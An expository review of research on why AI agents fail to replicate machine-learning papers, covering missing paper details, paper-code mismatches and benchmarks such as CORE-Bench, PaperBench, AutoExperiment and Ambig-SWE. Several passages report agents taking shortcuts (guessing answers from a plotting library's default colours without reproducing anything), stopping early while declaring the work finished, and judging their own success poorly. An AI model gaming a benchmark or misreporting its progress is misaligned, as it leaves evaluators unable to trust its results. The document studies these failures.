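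Missing details are well documented in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested three implementations of one algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), on a simulated running task. With the same network size, the implementations had average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. Each average came from only five runs, and results also varied substantially by chance. When the researchers ran TRPO ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' learning curves differed significantly.

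Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, looked for the source of a particular improvement. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a refinement of TRPO that scored higher on standard tasks. People generally credited its central idea, called clipping, which is meant to stop each update from changing the program's behaviour too much. But the standard PPO code also contained nine changes that the PPO paper did not describe or barely described. The code rescaled the rewards, for instance, and on some tasks it gradually lowered the learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO with and without such extras, tuning the main settings for each version, and got these average scores:

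| Simulated task | PPO with extras | PPO without | TRPO with extras | TRPO without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 2,791 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,043 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 674 | 1,030 | 586 |

Someone who implemented only the core method in the PPO paper would have gotten scores 15 to 17% below those of the full version. On Walker2d and Hopper, they would also have found no clear advantage over TRPO, since the confidence intervals overlap, and might reasonably have concluded that the paper was wrong. Adding the missing details usually changed the score more than switching between PPO and TRPO did. However, the standard code was public, so anyone willing to read it could find those details.

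Different implementations of PPO still gave very different results years later. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, tested five of them on 56 Atari games. Three reached superhuman scores in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15%. When the researchers repeated a published experiment that used another algorithm, switching to a different implementation reversed two of the three outcomes they tested.

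### Papers that disagree with their own code

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, collected mismatches between papers and code from a wider range of work than PPO, which has had unusually close scrutiny. They searched 10,636 GitHub issues about research code and 171 reports that each described an attempt to reproduce a single paper. Language models picked out likely cases, the researchers filtered them by hand, and two models then checked each remaining case against the paper and the code. This left 92 real discrepancies from 72 papers. The researchers added 543 artificial ones, most of them made by having a model alter working code.

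In 55% of the real cases, the code did something different from what the paper described. One paper described a layer that multiplied its inputs by one learned quantity and added another, but the code forced both quantities to lie between 0 and 1. In other cases, the code lacked a step that the paper described or contained an important component that the paper left out. Omissions from the paper accounted for half of the cases found through reproduction reports, but few of those found on GitHub. About half of the real discrepancies concerned the algorithm or the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Because the collection leaves out ordinary bugs and routine programming details, these are mostly differences in the science.

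Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models the text of each paper together with its code and asked them to list the discrepancies. The best two, GPT-5 Mini (August 2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026), each found 46.7% of the real ones. Models had the most trouble with details missing from the paper, because research code contains many details that a paper doesn't need to mention and a model has to work out which ones matter. For 20 papers from fields they knew well, the researchers added the models' correct new findings to the known discrepancies and counted 129 in total, or more than six per paper. These papers weren't a random sample, so we can't infer from them how common discrepancies are in general.

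An agent replicating from scratch has no code to compare with the paper, so it can't check whether the two agree. When they don't, the paper's instruction still looks complete and plausible, and an agent that follows it will build something the authors never ran. The agent may then fail to reproduce the reported result even though it read the paper correctly. It is unclear how often this happens, because Baumgärtner and Gurevych judged whether each discrepancy was meaningful but did not rerun the experiments to see whether it changed the results.

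### Does releasing code make papers worse?

Another mismatch concerns word2vec, a widely used method for representing words as lists of numbers. *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (Raff and Farris, 2022) reports that the code performs different steps from those described in the paper, and that nobody documented this publicly for six years. Raff and Farris partly blame the release of the code. Because researchers could run word2vec, they had little reason to rebuild it from the paper, and its authors faced little pressure to correct the description. More generally, authors who release code can leave awkward details out of the paper, and reviewers who see the code run may not check whether it matches the text.

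Raff and Farris present this as an opinion and say they are not sure how to design a good experiment to test it. Coakley and colleagues provide the closest thing to a test. They found that the share of papers describing the experimental setup rose by about 1.2 percentage points a year both before and after 2019. If code were replacing written description, that share should have fallen as more papers released code. Pseudocode became slightly less common until 2018 and slightly more common afterwards. However, the study recorded only whether a description was present, not how thorough it was, so the quality of the writing may still have fallen.

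Raff's replication record also gives the argument little support. Whether a paper's code had been released made no significant difference to how easily he could reproduce the paper without it. Authors who release code may be more careful in general but leave more details out of the text, and these two effects may have cancelled out. The results of Gundersen and colleagues suggest that withholding code makes papers harder to reproduce, so the argument is a poor reason to keep code private. Still, some authors may have expected readers to consult their code. When a benchmark forbids this, an agent replicating a paper from scratch may have to work from a description that was not meant to be complete.

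### From incomplete papers to failing agents

Papers leave out information that can change their results, but that may not be why agents fail to replicate them. Most of Raff's attempts succeeded without the authors' code or help, so a persistent expert can fill many of the gaps. Public code in a recent model's training data may also supply some of the missing details, such as PPO's undocumented extras.

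Human failures are hard to attribute as well. Gundersen and colleagues ran out of time on 12 papers. They abandoned two others because of the text, but could not tell whether the papers lacked detail or they lacked the knowledge to follow them. Their comparison of papers with and without code has a similar weakness, because the two groups may also have differed in difficulty.

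## Benchmarks that supply the code and benchmarks that withhold it

CORE-Bench, which appeared in 2024, gives agents a paper's code, while PaperBench, which appeared in April 2025, withholds it. By June 2026 the best agents solved all or nearly all of CORE-Bench's tasks, whereas no agent in PaperBench's launch experiments averaged more than 26%. The missing code may not explain the whole gap, because the two benchmarks also differ in their papers, their scoring and the models tested on them.

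### CORE-Bench, from launch to saturation

Each CORE-Bench task comes from Code Ocean, a website where researchers bundle a paper's code, data and software so others can run them. The original test set had 45 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. At the hardest of three levels, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file, but no other instructions for setting up the environment or running the programs. It has to get the code working and then answer questions about the output, such as which study group has the highest median in a figure.

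Early agents often failed because they could not resolve conflicts between software versions. Later agents got past this obstacle, according to *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Nicholas Carlini submitted one built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and it scored close to the maximum after manual corrections to a few grades. Nadgir and colleagues then examined the logs of strong agents and found faults in much of the benchmark. Fifteen tasks contained errors: seven had grading problems, four could not be solved, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had the wrong answer in its key. In 20 tasks, including four of those 15, an agent could get the answer without reproducing anything. For example, one question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting library's default order of colours.

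Of the 45 tasks, 31 had at least one fault. Nobody had noticed most of these faults while agents were weaker, because the agents rarely got far enough to take a shortcut or give a right answer that the grader would reject.

The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, drops 16 tasks, repairs 15 and adds ten, for a total of 39. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them with a harness called CORE-Agent, and several other agents missed only one. With so few tasks, even a perfect score has a 95% confidence interval extending down to 91%, so these agents are effectively tied. Nadgir and colleagues also assembled 19 tasks drawn mostly from engineering and physics, which the original benchmark did not cover. Twelve agents scored between 84% and 100% on these, and two solved them all. The researchers had removed five tasks after inspecting these same agents' failures, so the scores are slightly too high if any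 of the five was fair. Still, agents' skill at rerunning code clearly extends beyond the fields in which developers had been testing them.

### How much depended on the harness

At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the corrected tasks with OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI, but only 51.3% with CORE-Agent. This 44-point gap is larger than the gap between any two models that Nadgir and colleagues tested with Codex CLI. CORE-Agent also produced the only perfect score and allowed five hours per task, compared with 45 minutes for Codex CLI, so it is not simply a bad harness.

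Part of the difference came from how the agent looked for its answers. GPT-5.4 read them off an image of a figure in 56% of its runs with CORE-Agent, but in 1% with Codex CLI. Across the models tested, reading a figure worked 93% of the time when the code had first run cleanly, and about half the time when the agent had given up on the code. Updating a harness can also change accuracy. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with one version of Codex CLI than with a later one, in which it ran fewer commands and wrote a quarter as much output.

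The logs also allow a rough comparison between repairing the original code and replacing it. When agents diagnosed a problem and made a targeted repair, they succeeded in 95.2% of 269 cases. When they abandoned the original program and rewrote it, they succeeded in 67.8% of 59. The gap was almost the same on the 26 tasks where both strategies appeared. This fits the idea that rebuilding a method is harder than running it, even when the task and grading are the same. However, agents probably tended to rewrite code after repairs had failed, so the rewriting group would contain more runs that were already going badly. The agents could also read the code they were replacing, unlike an agent replicating a paper from scratch.

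Agents were poor at judging whether they had succeeded. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents repeatedly and asked each how confident it was in its answer. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32%, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Agents will probably find it even harder to recognise a correct result when they have to write the code themselves than when they are given the original code.

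### How PaperBench grades a replication

PaperBench contains 20 machine-learning papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) selected for special presentation. The agent has to replicate all of a paper's main experiments and submit a folder of code with a script that runs everything from the beginning. The graders copy the folder to a fresh machine with one GPU and run the script there, which helps the judge distinguish results that the code generates from numbers that the agent typed into a file. Starace and colleagues allowed each script 12 hours, but the agents' scripts ran for an average of only 5.5 minutes, so many of them can't have done much of the training that the papers describe.

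The judge then works through a rubric, which one of the paper's original authors helped to write. The rubric is a tree. Its root is the replication of the whole paper, which divides into the main contributions, then into experiments, and finally into small criteria that the judge marks as passed or failed. The smallest rubric has 69 of these criteria and the largest has 1,963. Across the 20 papers there are 8,316, and they are of three types:

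- 3,674 code-development criteria, which a submission passes if it contains a correct implementation of some part of the paper.
- 4,076 execution criteria, which it passes if the script actually carried out a particular step.
- 566 result criteria, which it passes if the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper.

Each item in the tree has a weight that reflects its importance relative to its neighbours. An item's score is the weighted average of the scores of the items below it, and the score at the root is the replication score. The agent never sees the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper which experiments matter.

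In a small invented rubric, for example, the root has one branch for building the method, with weight 1, and one for the main experiment, with weight 2. The method branch has two criteria of equal weight. The experiment branch has three, and the one for the result has twice the weight of each of the other two.

| Criterion | Type | Share of the full score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
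| The network matches the description | Code | 1/6 | Pass | Pass |
| The loss function matches the description | Code | 1/6 | Pass | Fail |
| The training code covers both methods | Code | 1/6 | Pass | Pass |
| The script trains both methods on every dataset | Execution | 1/6 | Fail | Pass |
| The new method beats the baseline | Result | 1/3 | Fail | Fail |

Agent A writes all the code correctly, but its script crashes before training starts. It gets 1.0 for the method branch and (1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25 for the experiment, so its replication score is (1 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.25)/3 = 0.50. Agent B implements the wrong loss function and then runs everything successfully. It gets 0.5 for each branch, so its replication score is also 0.50. The scores are equal even though the agents need quite different help, and neither has replicated the paper's finding.

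### The launch results

Starace and colleagues tested six models from late 2024 and early 2025, giving each up to 12 hours per attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 21.0%, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 13.2%. The other four scored 6% or less. Much stronger models have since replaced all six, so these scores are useful mainly for understanding the benchmark.

Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped well before its time was up, either declaring the replication finished or reporting a problem it couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues therefore built a second harness that removed the option to stop and instructed the model to take one step at a time. With it, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. This is good evidence that stopping early had lowered o1's score substantially, although the new instructions may have produced some of the gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score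 fell from 21.0% to 16.1% with the same harness, possibly because the instructions suited OpenAI's models better. Persistence alone was not enough for o1 to score highly, since it still averaged only 26.0% when its limit was extended to 36 hours.

The scores for each type of criterion show where the credit came from:

| Agent or group | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first harness | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
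| o1, unable to stop early | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, unable to stop early, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best of three PhDs, on three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Almost all of the agents' credit was for code, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average of 21% does not mean that it replicated one paper in five. The highest score for any 12-hour run on a single paper was 68%. That run was unusual for its model, o3-mini, whose other two attempts at the same paper with the same harness scored 54% and 14%.

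These results are weak evidence about whether papers leave out too much. An omitted detail would typically lead to code that runs but gives a different number from the paper's. The launch agents mostly failed earlier, because they wrote code but never got the experiments to run. An agent that worked this way would have scored badly even if it had known every omitted detail.

### Agents and PhDs over time

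For the human baseline in the last row of the table, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. The participants made three independent attempts at each of four papers, under conditions similar to the agents'. They worked part-time, and after a week the researchers gave more time only to the best attempt at each paper.

At first o1 was ahead, because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, while the PhDs were perhaps still digesting the paper. But its score then mostly levelled off, and the PhDs overtook it after about 24 hours of work. On the three papers for which attempts continued to 48 hours, the PhDs reached 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. The harness in this experiment prevented o1 from stopping, so it kept working during the plateau but did not find ways to improve what it had.

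The comparison favoured the PhDs in several ways. Each worked on a paper they felt confident about replicating, and they could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Their score is also the best of three attempts, whereas o1's is an average over repeated runs. With only three papers, the size of the gap is very uncertain.

The PhDs had the same paper and clarifications as the agent, and time to run experiments, yet they met less than a tenth of the result criteria by weight. This may be because the papers still lacked essential details, 48 hours was too short, or the rubrics were unusually demanding. Starace and colleagues do not expect even the papers' original code to get full marks, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs. A score of 100% is therefore a poor measure of what a competent person can do with these papers.

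### Why code-only scores look so much better

Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour attempt by o1 at PaperBench cost $400 in model fees for each paper, plus $66 for the judge. They therefore released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which nobody runs the submitted code and the judge grades only the code-development criteria. With the same harness, o1 scored 43.4% on this variant and 24.4% on the full benchmark.

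The code-only score is higher because it leaves out the criteria that agents most often fail. In the invented rubric, both agents score 50% on the full benchmark. On the code-only variant, Agent A would score 100%, and Agent B would score 83% if the branches kept their weights. The variant would therefore rank Agent A higher, even though its program crashes and Agent B's runs.

For o1, Starace and colleagues found that the full score was roughly 0.45 times the code-only score plus 5 points. With a code-only score of 43.4%, this formula gives about 24.5%, very close to the actual full score. But the correlation was only 0.48, so the code-only score accounts for about 23% of the variation in the full score. The formula also applies only to o1, and a model better at running its experiments would have a different one. The judge is also less accurate on code than on results.

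Mixing up the two kinds of score can make it seem that agents have overtaken people. Aigazine, a technology news site, reported that DeepCode, a University of Hong Kong system that turns papers into code, outscored PhD researchers by 75.9% to 72.4%. The 72.4% matches the PhDs' score on the code criteria alone, and they scored 41.4% on the full benchmark. DeepCode may be as good as the PhDs at writing code for these papers, but the comparison does not show that it can reproduce the papers' results.

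### Scores since 2025

Later PaperBench scores are hard to compare with the first ones. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had scored within one point of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then its best model on the benchmark, and later that month that GPT-5.2-Codex had beaten both. These tests used only ten of the 20 papers, chosen because each needs less than 10 gigabytes of external data, and unlike the agents tested at launch, the models could not browse the web. OpenAI apparently used the full variant, since its description covers running the experiments as well as writing the code, but it did not name the harness or the judge. GPT-5.2-Codex also ran at a higher reasoning effort than GPT-5.2, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from the model.

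LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 63.5% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model but does not specify which papers, variant, harness or judge were used. Without knowing the variant, we can't tell whether the score is remarkable, because it would be far above the PhDs' 41.4% on the full benchmark but below their 72.4% on the code-only variant.

By July 2026, OpenAI no longer used PaperBench to judge whether its models could speed up AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a revised set of five tests. OpenAI says that it wanted more realistic tasks, and that some older tests had become too easy or contained problems that no model could solve. Its examples don't include PaperBench, so its reason for dropping that test is unclear. In one replacement, agents try to shorten the training time of a small language model. In another, they compete on Kaggle problems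 and may check their score on the hidden test data up to three times. The new set includes debugging real research experiments, but in much of it the agent can measure its own progress, which an agent replicating a paper usually can't do.

Newer benchmarks suggest that agents can earn a good deal of partial credit but still rarely complete a reproduction. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best configuration earned 59.08% of the available partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (13.98%). On 71 tasks, no configuration fully succeeded. Agents often built plausible models and ran simulations, but did worst at validating what they had produced. *PRBench* (March 2026) found a similar pattern in 30 physics tasks, where the best agent scored 34% and none completed a task from end to end. These benchmarks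 cover different papers and fields from PaperBench, so we can't infer from them how a current model would score on it.

### How benchmark builders remove vagueness

Benchmark builders have to make sure that the tasks can be done, which usually means removing some of the vagueness that made the original work hard. CORE-Bench uses only papers whose code somebody has already confirmed will run. The agent may struggle to install an old library, but it can rely on the code working once it is set up. The corrected version of the benchmark also fixes or drops ambiguous questions, such as one that asked for the best accuracy on "a test dataset" without specifying which one.

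Nadgir and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives some idea of what this filter does. Five researchers tried to rerun 20 papers with and without the help of GPT-5.4. Ten were social-science papers that the Institute for Replication had already assessed, including two that had fallen short of a perfect reproduction. The other ten were award-winning machine-learning papers whose reproducibility the researchers did not know beforehand. At least one attempt matched the chosen result for eight of the machine-learning papers. Of the other two, one gave a different number and one gave no usable result. GPT-5.4 needed no human help in 19 of its 25 sessions across all 20 papers. So rerunning machine-learning papers usually works even without CORE-Bench's filter, but the papers in this experiment were easier than average to rerun, since each had public code and data and needed less than about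 45 minutes of computing. Social-science papers can be much harder, judging by *PaperRepro* (2026), whose system correctly assessed their reproducibility in only 50.9% of 112 cases.

PaperBench's builders could not rely on working code, so they screened the papers and added clarifications. They rejected papers that did not give enough detail, along with any that needed several machines, closed models or new data from people. They wrote to authors about 42 suitable papers, and 20 agreed to help. Those authors checked the rubric and clarified ambiguous parts of the method in an addendum that the agent receives. The addendum also states which parts of the paper the agent can ignore. Raff had a much higher success rate with papers whose authors answered his questions, which suggests that this kind of help can matter a great deal. PaperBench therefore tests agents on papers that are clearer than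 usual and come with some help from their authors.

Software engineering had the same problem, and its benchmark builders dealt with it more drastically. To make SWE-bench Verified, they screened out vague issues and ones with overly specific tests. This makes sense because an agent should not lose marks for failing to guess what a hidden test requires. But it also means that SWE-bench Verified measures how well agents fix clearly described bugs.

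The screening therefore accounts for some of the apparent difference between engineering and replication. Benchmark builders remove vague bug reports as defective, but when a paper is vague, they fill the worst gaps and leave the rest as part of the task. An agent might do just as badly with a vague bug report, but only its failures on vague papers would appear in the scores. To find out whether replication is harder for some other reason, we would have to compare it with equally vague engineering tasks.

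### What the comparison can tell us

CORE-Bench and PaperBench differ in far more than whether the agent has the code:

| | CORE-Bench v1.1 | PaperBench at launch |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | Code and data that somebody has already run | Paper and authors' clarifications |
| Papers | 39, from three broad fields | 20, all in machine learning |
| Work required | Answer one or more questions about the output | Replicate all the main experiments |
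| Time limit | 45 minutes or five hours, depending on the harness | 12 hours |
| Reported score | Share of tasks solved | Average partial credit |
| Models tested | GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Models from late 2024 and early 2025 |

Some of these differences exaggerate the effect of withholding the code. The CORE-Bench agents used much newer models, and their tasks were far smaller. Even with every detail it needed, an agent might not finish all of a PaperBench paper's experiments in 12 hours. The difference in scoring understates the effect, because PaperBench gives credit for unfinished work. If it counted only complete replications, as CORE-Bench does, every agent's score at launch would have been zero.

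The benchmarks also differ in how closely a result must match. CORE-Bench's builders could rerun each paper's code to see how much the results varied. The grader accepts a number within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which another run of the same code should usually land. For n runs with mean m and standard deviation s, this interval is m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n), where t depends on the number of runs. If three runs give accuracies of 79.5%, 80.0% and 80.5%, then s is 0.5, t is 4.30, and the grader accepts anything from about 77.5% to 82.5%. If all three runs give exactly the same number, the agent has to match it almost exactly. PaperBench has no such rule, and some of its result criteria require only a pattern, such as removing one component lowering the average score in every setting. An agent could meet that criterion with numbers well outside a CORE-Bench interval, or miss it because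 of a single unlucky run.

Testing a current model on PaperBench would remove one of these differences but introduce another, since the authors' code for almost all the papers is online and newer models may have trained on it. The two benchmarks support a narrower conclusion than the gap in their scores suggests. Current agents can nearly always rerun code that is known to work, so trouble installing and running software can no longer explain most failures to replicate a paper. The 2025 PaperBench results do not show whether the remaining trouble comes from missing information, the amount of work, or how those older models used their time.

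A better test would keep the paper, the model and the grading the same and change only how much of the original work the agent receives. Some benchmarks, such as AutoExperiment, come closer to this than CORE-Bench or PaperBench. According to *NatureBench* (2026), AutoExperiment hides progressively more of a paper's code and tests whether the agent can still reproduce the reported experiments.

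## Controlled experiments that change how much the agent is told

### Hiding a paper's code one function at a time

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoExperiment, a benchmark presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Kim and colleagues chose four machine-learning papers that other researchers had already replicated. In the papers' code, they found 85 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) that the experiments fail without. The functions averaged 26 lines.

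In each task, the agent gets the paper with its numerical results removed, the code with one or more functions missing, and the command that runs the experiments. It has to write the missing functions, run the command and report the results. It passes if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces. Tasks with one missing function have six results to match on average. The agent is limited to 50 actions, 30 minutes and $1 of model use, however many functions are missing.

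In one task, the missing function penalised an image classifier for relying on parts of a picture outside a marked box. The paper gives the formula, and an agent running GPT-4o turned it into code in a single edit. The program then crashed because two arrays were on different processors. Crashes like this were common, with 69.4% of first attempts failing to run.

| Model | One function missing (85 tasks) | Two missing (94 tasks) |
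|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% |

With five functions missing, most of these models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, almost never passed. Most of this steep fall is what we would expect if every function were equally hard, because the agent has to get all of them right. An agent that writes each function correctly 36.5% of the time, independently, will get two right 13.3% of the time and five right 0.6% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this predicts 12 or 13 passes out of 94 with two functions missing. It got nine, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only GPT-4o mini did clearly worse than this calculation predicts. Kim and colleagues take the fall as a sign that agents find it hard to move from rerunning code to replicating from scratch, but each extra function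 need not have been any harder than the first.

The sample is also small. The pass rates for one missing function are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and all the tasks come from the same four codebases. For larger numbers of missing functions, Kim and colleagues tested at most 100 combinations, although there are 275,990 possible sets of five.

Repeated attempts helped less than expected. When GPT-4o had five attempts at each single-function task and got credit for the best, its pass rate rose from 35.3% to 48.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 31.8% to 42.2%. If GPT-4o's failures had been random and equally likely on every task, it would have passed 89% of the tasks within five attempts. But it failed about half of them on all five, so something specific to those tasks was causing the failures.

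That obstacle was probably not a lack of information from the paper. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 34.1% of tasks without the paper, only one task fewer than with it. The agents could often infer what a function should do from the code around it. The paper mattered more as more of that code was removed, and with four functions missing, GPT-4o passed no tasks without it. Even then, giving the agent only the relevant passages was not significantly better than giving it the whole paper. Access to the surrounding code mattered much more. In a smaller test, agents passed 13.9% of tasks when they could not retrieve related code and 41.7% with the best retrieval method.

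An agent that had to write only one missing function had nearly all the information it could need, including a paper that Kim and colleagues had selected because it closely matched its code. The agent still failed about two-thirds of the time. Some details may have appeared in neither the paper nor the remaining code, but most of these failures seem to come from trouble writing and debugging code.

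### Hints for a known improvement

In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) gave the agent complete starting code and varied how much they told it about the next step. Their tasks come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train GPT-2, a small language model, to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three. In each of 19 tasks, the agent receives the training script behind one record and has to match the speed of the next record.

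The agent may get no hint, or any of three kinds: pseudocode for the change, a description of it in ordinary prose, or a miniature paper about it. A language model drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them. The score is the share of the speed-up that the agent recovers:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record were ten minutes and the new one eight, an agent that trained the model in nine minutes would score 50%.

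Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. Zhao and colleagues ran each model with five methods of searching for a solution, and the averages with hints ranged as follows:

| Model | Pseudocode | Prose | Mini-paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 40–43% | 16–26% | 12–25% | 24–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7–20% | 6–10% | 9–20% | 24–41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13–23% | 9–19% | 15–24% | 14–26% |
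| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5–18% | 3–14% | 6–34% | 10–31% |

Pseudocode more than doubled what o3-mini could recover, so missing information was holding it back. The mini-paper, the closest of the three hints to what a replicating agent normally gets, helped much less. Either o3-mini had trouble turning prose into code, or the pseudocode contained details that the mini-paper lacked. The hints weren't designed to contain the same information, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

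More text did not always help. Adding the prose description to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's average with all five search methods, although it generally helped DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Without a hint it often left the script mostly unchanged, whereas with one it attempted a complicated change and broke something. These results conflict with the assumption in Li and colleagues' theory that extra resources never make an agent worse.

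One record relied on FlexAttention, a software module released so recently that the models may never have seen it in training. To test whether this explained the agents' poor results on that record, Zhao and colleagues gave them a blog post explaining the module, with examples. The share recovered fell from 9% to 7% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 10% to 6% for o3-mini. If the models did lack knowledge of the module, the blog post did not make up for it.

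The speedrun tasks have a precise goal, working code to start from and a timer that shows whether each change helped. Even with every hint, the best combination of model and search method recovered less than half of the speed-up. Some of the remaining gap may come from tuning details that the short hints left out, but much of it must come from the agent's difficulty in implementing changes that the hints describe. So agents from early 2025 could fail badly at reproducing research even when the task was closed-ended.

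Errors also accumulated when the agent had to build on its own work. In a separate test, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the first speed-up. When it tried to add the second improvement to its own script, it recovered only about 20% of that speed-up, compared with about 60% when it started from the official script. By the third improvement to its own script, it recovered nothing. An agent replicating a paper from scratch is in the same position, because it always builds on its own earlier code.

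### Taking detail out of software issues

Benchmark builders usually discard vague bug reports, but *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) deliberately created some from the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. It tested agents under three conditions. In the first, the agent got the full issue and hints from the developers' discussion. In the second, it got only a summary, which GPT-4o was instructed to make too abstract to solve the issue from. In the third, it got the same summary but had to question a simulated user before starting work. GPT-4o also played this user, with access to the full issue and a list of the files that needed changing.

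Vagueness alone did hurt ordinary engineering. All six models resolved significantly more issues when they could ask questions than when they had only the summary, by up to 74% in relative terms. All six did better still with the full issue. The table gives each model's success rate with questions as a share of its rate with the full issue:

| Model | Share of full performance reached by asking questions |
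|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | Up to 80% |
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 54% |

The experiment probably exaggerates the size of the effect, because the summaries preserved on average only about 18% of the original wording, and real vague issues usually contain more clues, such as error messages or fragments of code. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not test naturally vague issues because no full versions exist for comparison. Still, the experiment supports the suspicion that screening out vague tasks makes engineering look easier.

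Agents could also fail after getting the right information. By one measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku got almost exactly the same amount of new information from their questions, but Sonnet resolved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku resolved 26.8%. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked where the relevant file was, got the answer, and then searched the whole codebase for the file anyway.

Agents were also poor at noticing missing information. In another experiment, each agent received either a full issue or a summary and could ask questions. When told to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 went ahead without questions on 44% of the summaries. With a much stronger prompt, this fell to 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the three prompts tested. An agent replicating a paper usually has nobody to ask, but it still needs to recognise a gap before it can look for the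 answer in a cited paper or test the alternatives.

The simulated user is much like an author who answers a reader's emails. A working copy of the original program would help even more, because the agent could run any input through both programs and find where their outputs first differ. It would then not need a complete description. Rebuilding an undocumented program with a working copy at hand may therefore be easier than replicating a well-written paper, because the published results allow only a few comparisons and each may take hours of training.

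Missing details are unlikely to matter equally. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a later study of 700 underspecified software issues, uses Shapley values to estimate how strongly each category of information is associated with success. A Shapley value is the average change in the result when one item is added to different combinations of the others, so it can capture the value of a detail that helps only alongside another. The method would also suit research papers, whose settings can interact in the same way.

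### Supplying what the paper leaves out

Other researchers have tried to supply what real papers leave out and measured how much the agents improved. Li and colleagues built a system that supplements the paper with cited code, feedback from runs and collected conventions. They tested it on 40 papers about recommender systems, time series and graph learning, all from 2025 or later. Each result is a performance gap, the difference between the official code's score and the agent's, divided by the larger of the two scores. If the official code scores 80 and the agent's code scores 72, the gap is 10%.

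With Claude Opus 4.5, the system had an average gap of 10.04%. The gap was about 3% for long-term forecasting and 25% for detecting anomalies in time series. AutoReproduce, the best rival system, averaged 34.7% with the same model, although it too takes code from cited papers. A general-purpose agent averaged about 80%, but code that fails to run counts as a 100% gap, so this last figure probably reflects many crashes as well as wrong details.

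Li and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

| What they removed | Gap, recommender systems | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Comparison with the code of cited papers | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Conventions from similar papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Filter that discards less relevant cited papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Feedback from running the code | 49.6% | 52.3% |

The cited code and the conventions both supply information from outside the paper, and removing either made the results much worse. Conventions collected by another model also helped, with average gains of 9.4% to 13.2% across four different models, and those collected by a smaller model improved the results of larger ones. The receiving models had not found these conventions themselves, so the gain is hard to explain by anything other than the added information.

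Feedback made the biggest difference, but it combined several kinds of help. The agent got error messages, which any programmer would use, and repeated chances to revise its code. It also got the distance from the reported result, which it could use for tuning. Three experts per task rated the finished code 8.49 out of 10 on average for fidelity and completeness, compared with 6.23 for AutoReproduce's, so the system was probably not just tuning its code to match the reported result. Still, the 10.04% comes from an agent that had access to that distance.

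Removing the filter did more damage than removing the comparison with cited code. This may be because irrelevant code is worse than none. But the system also uses the filter's scores to group papers when it collects conventions, so removing the filter affects more than one component.

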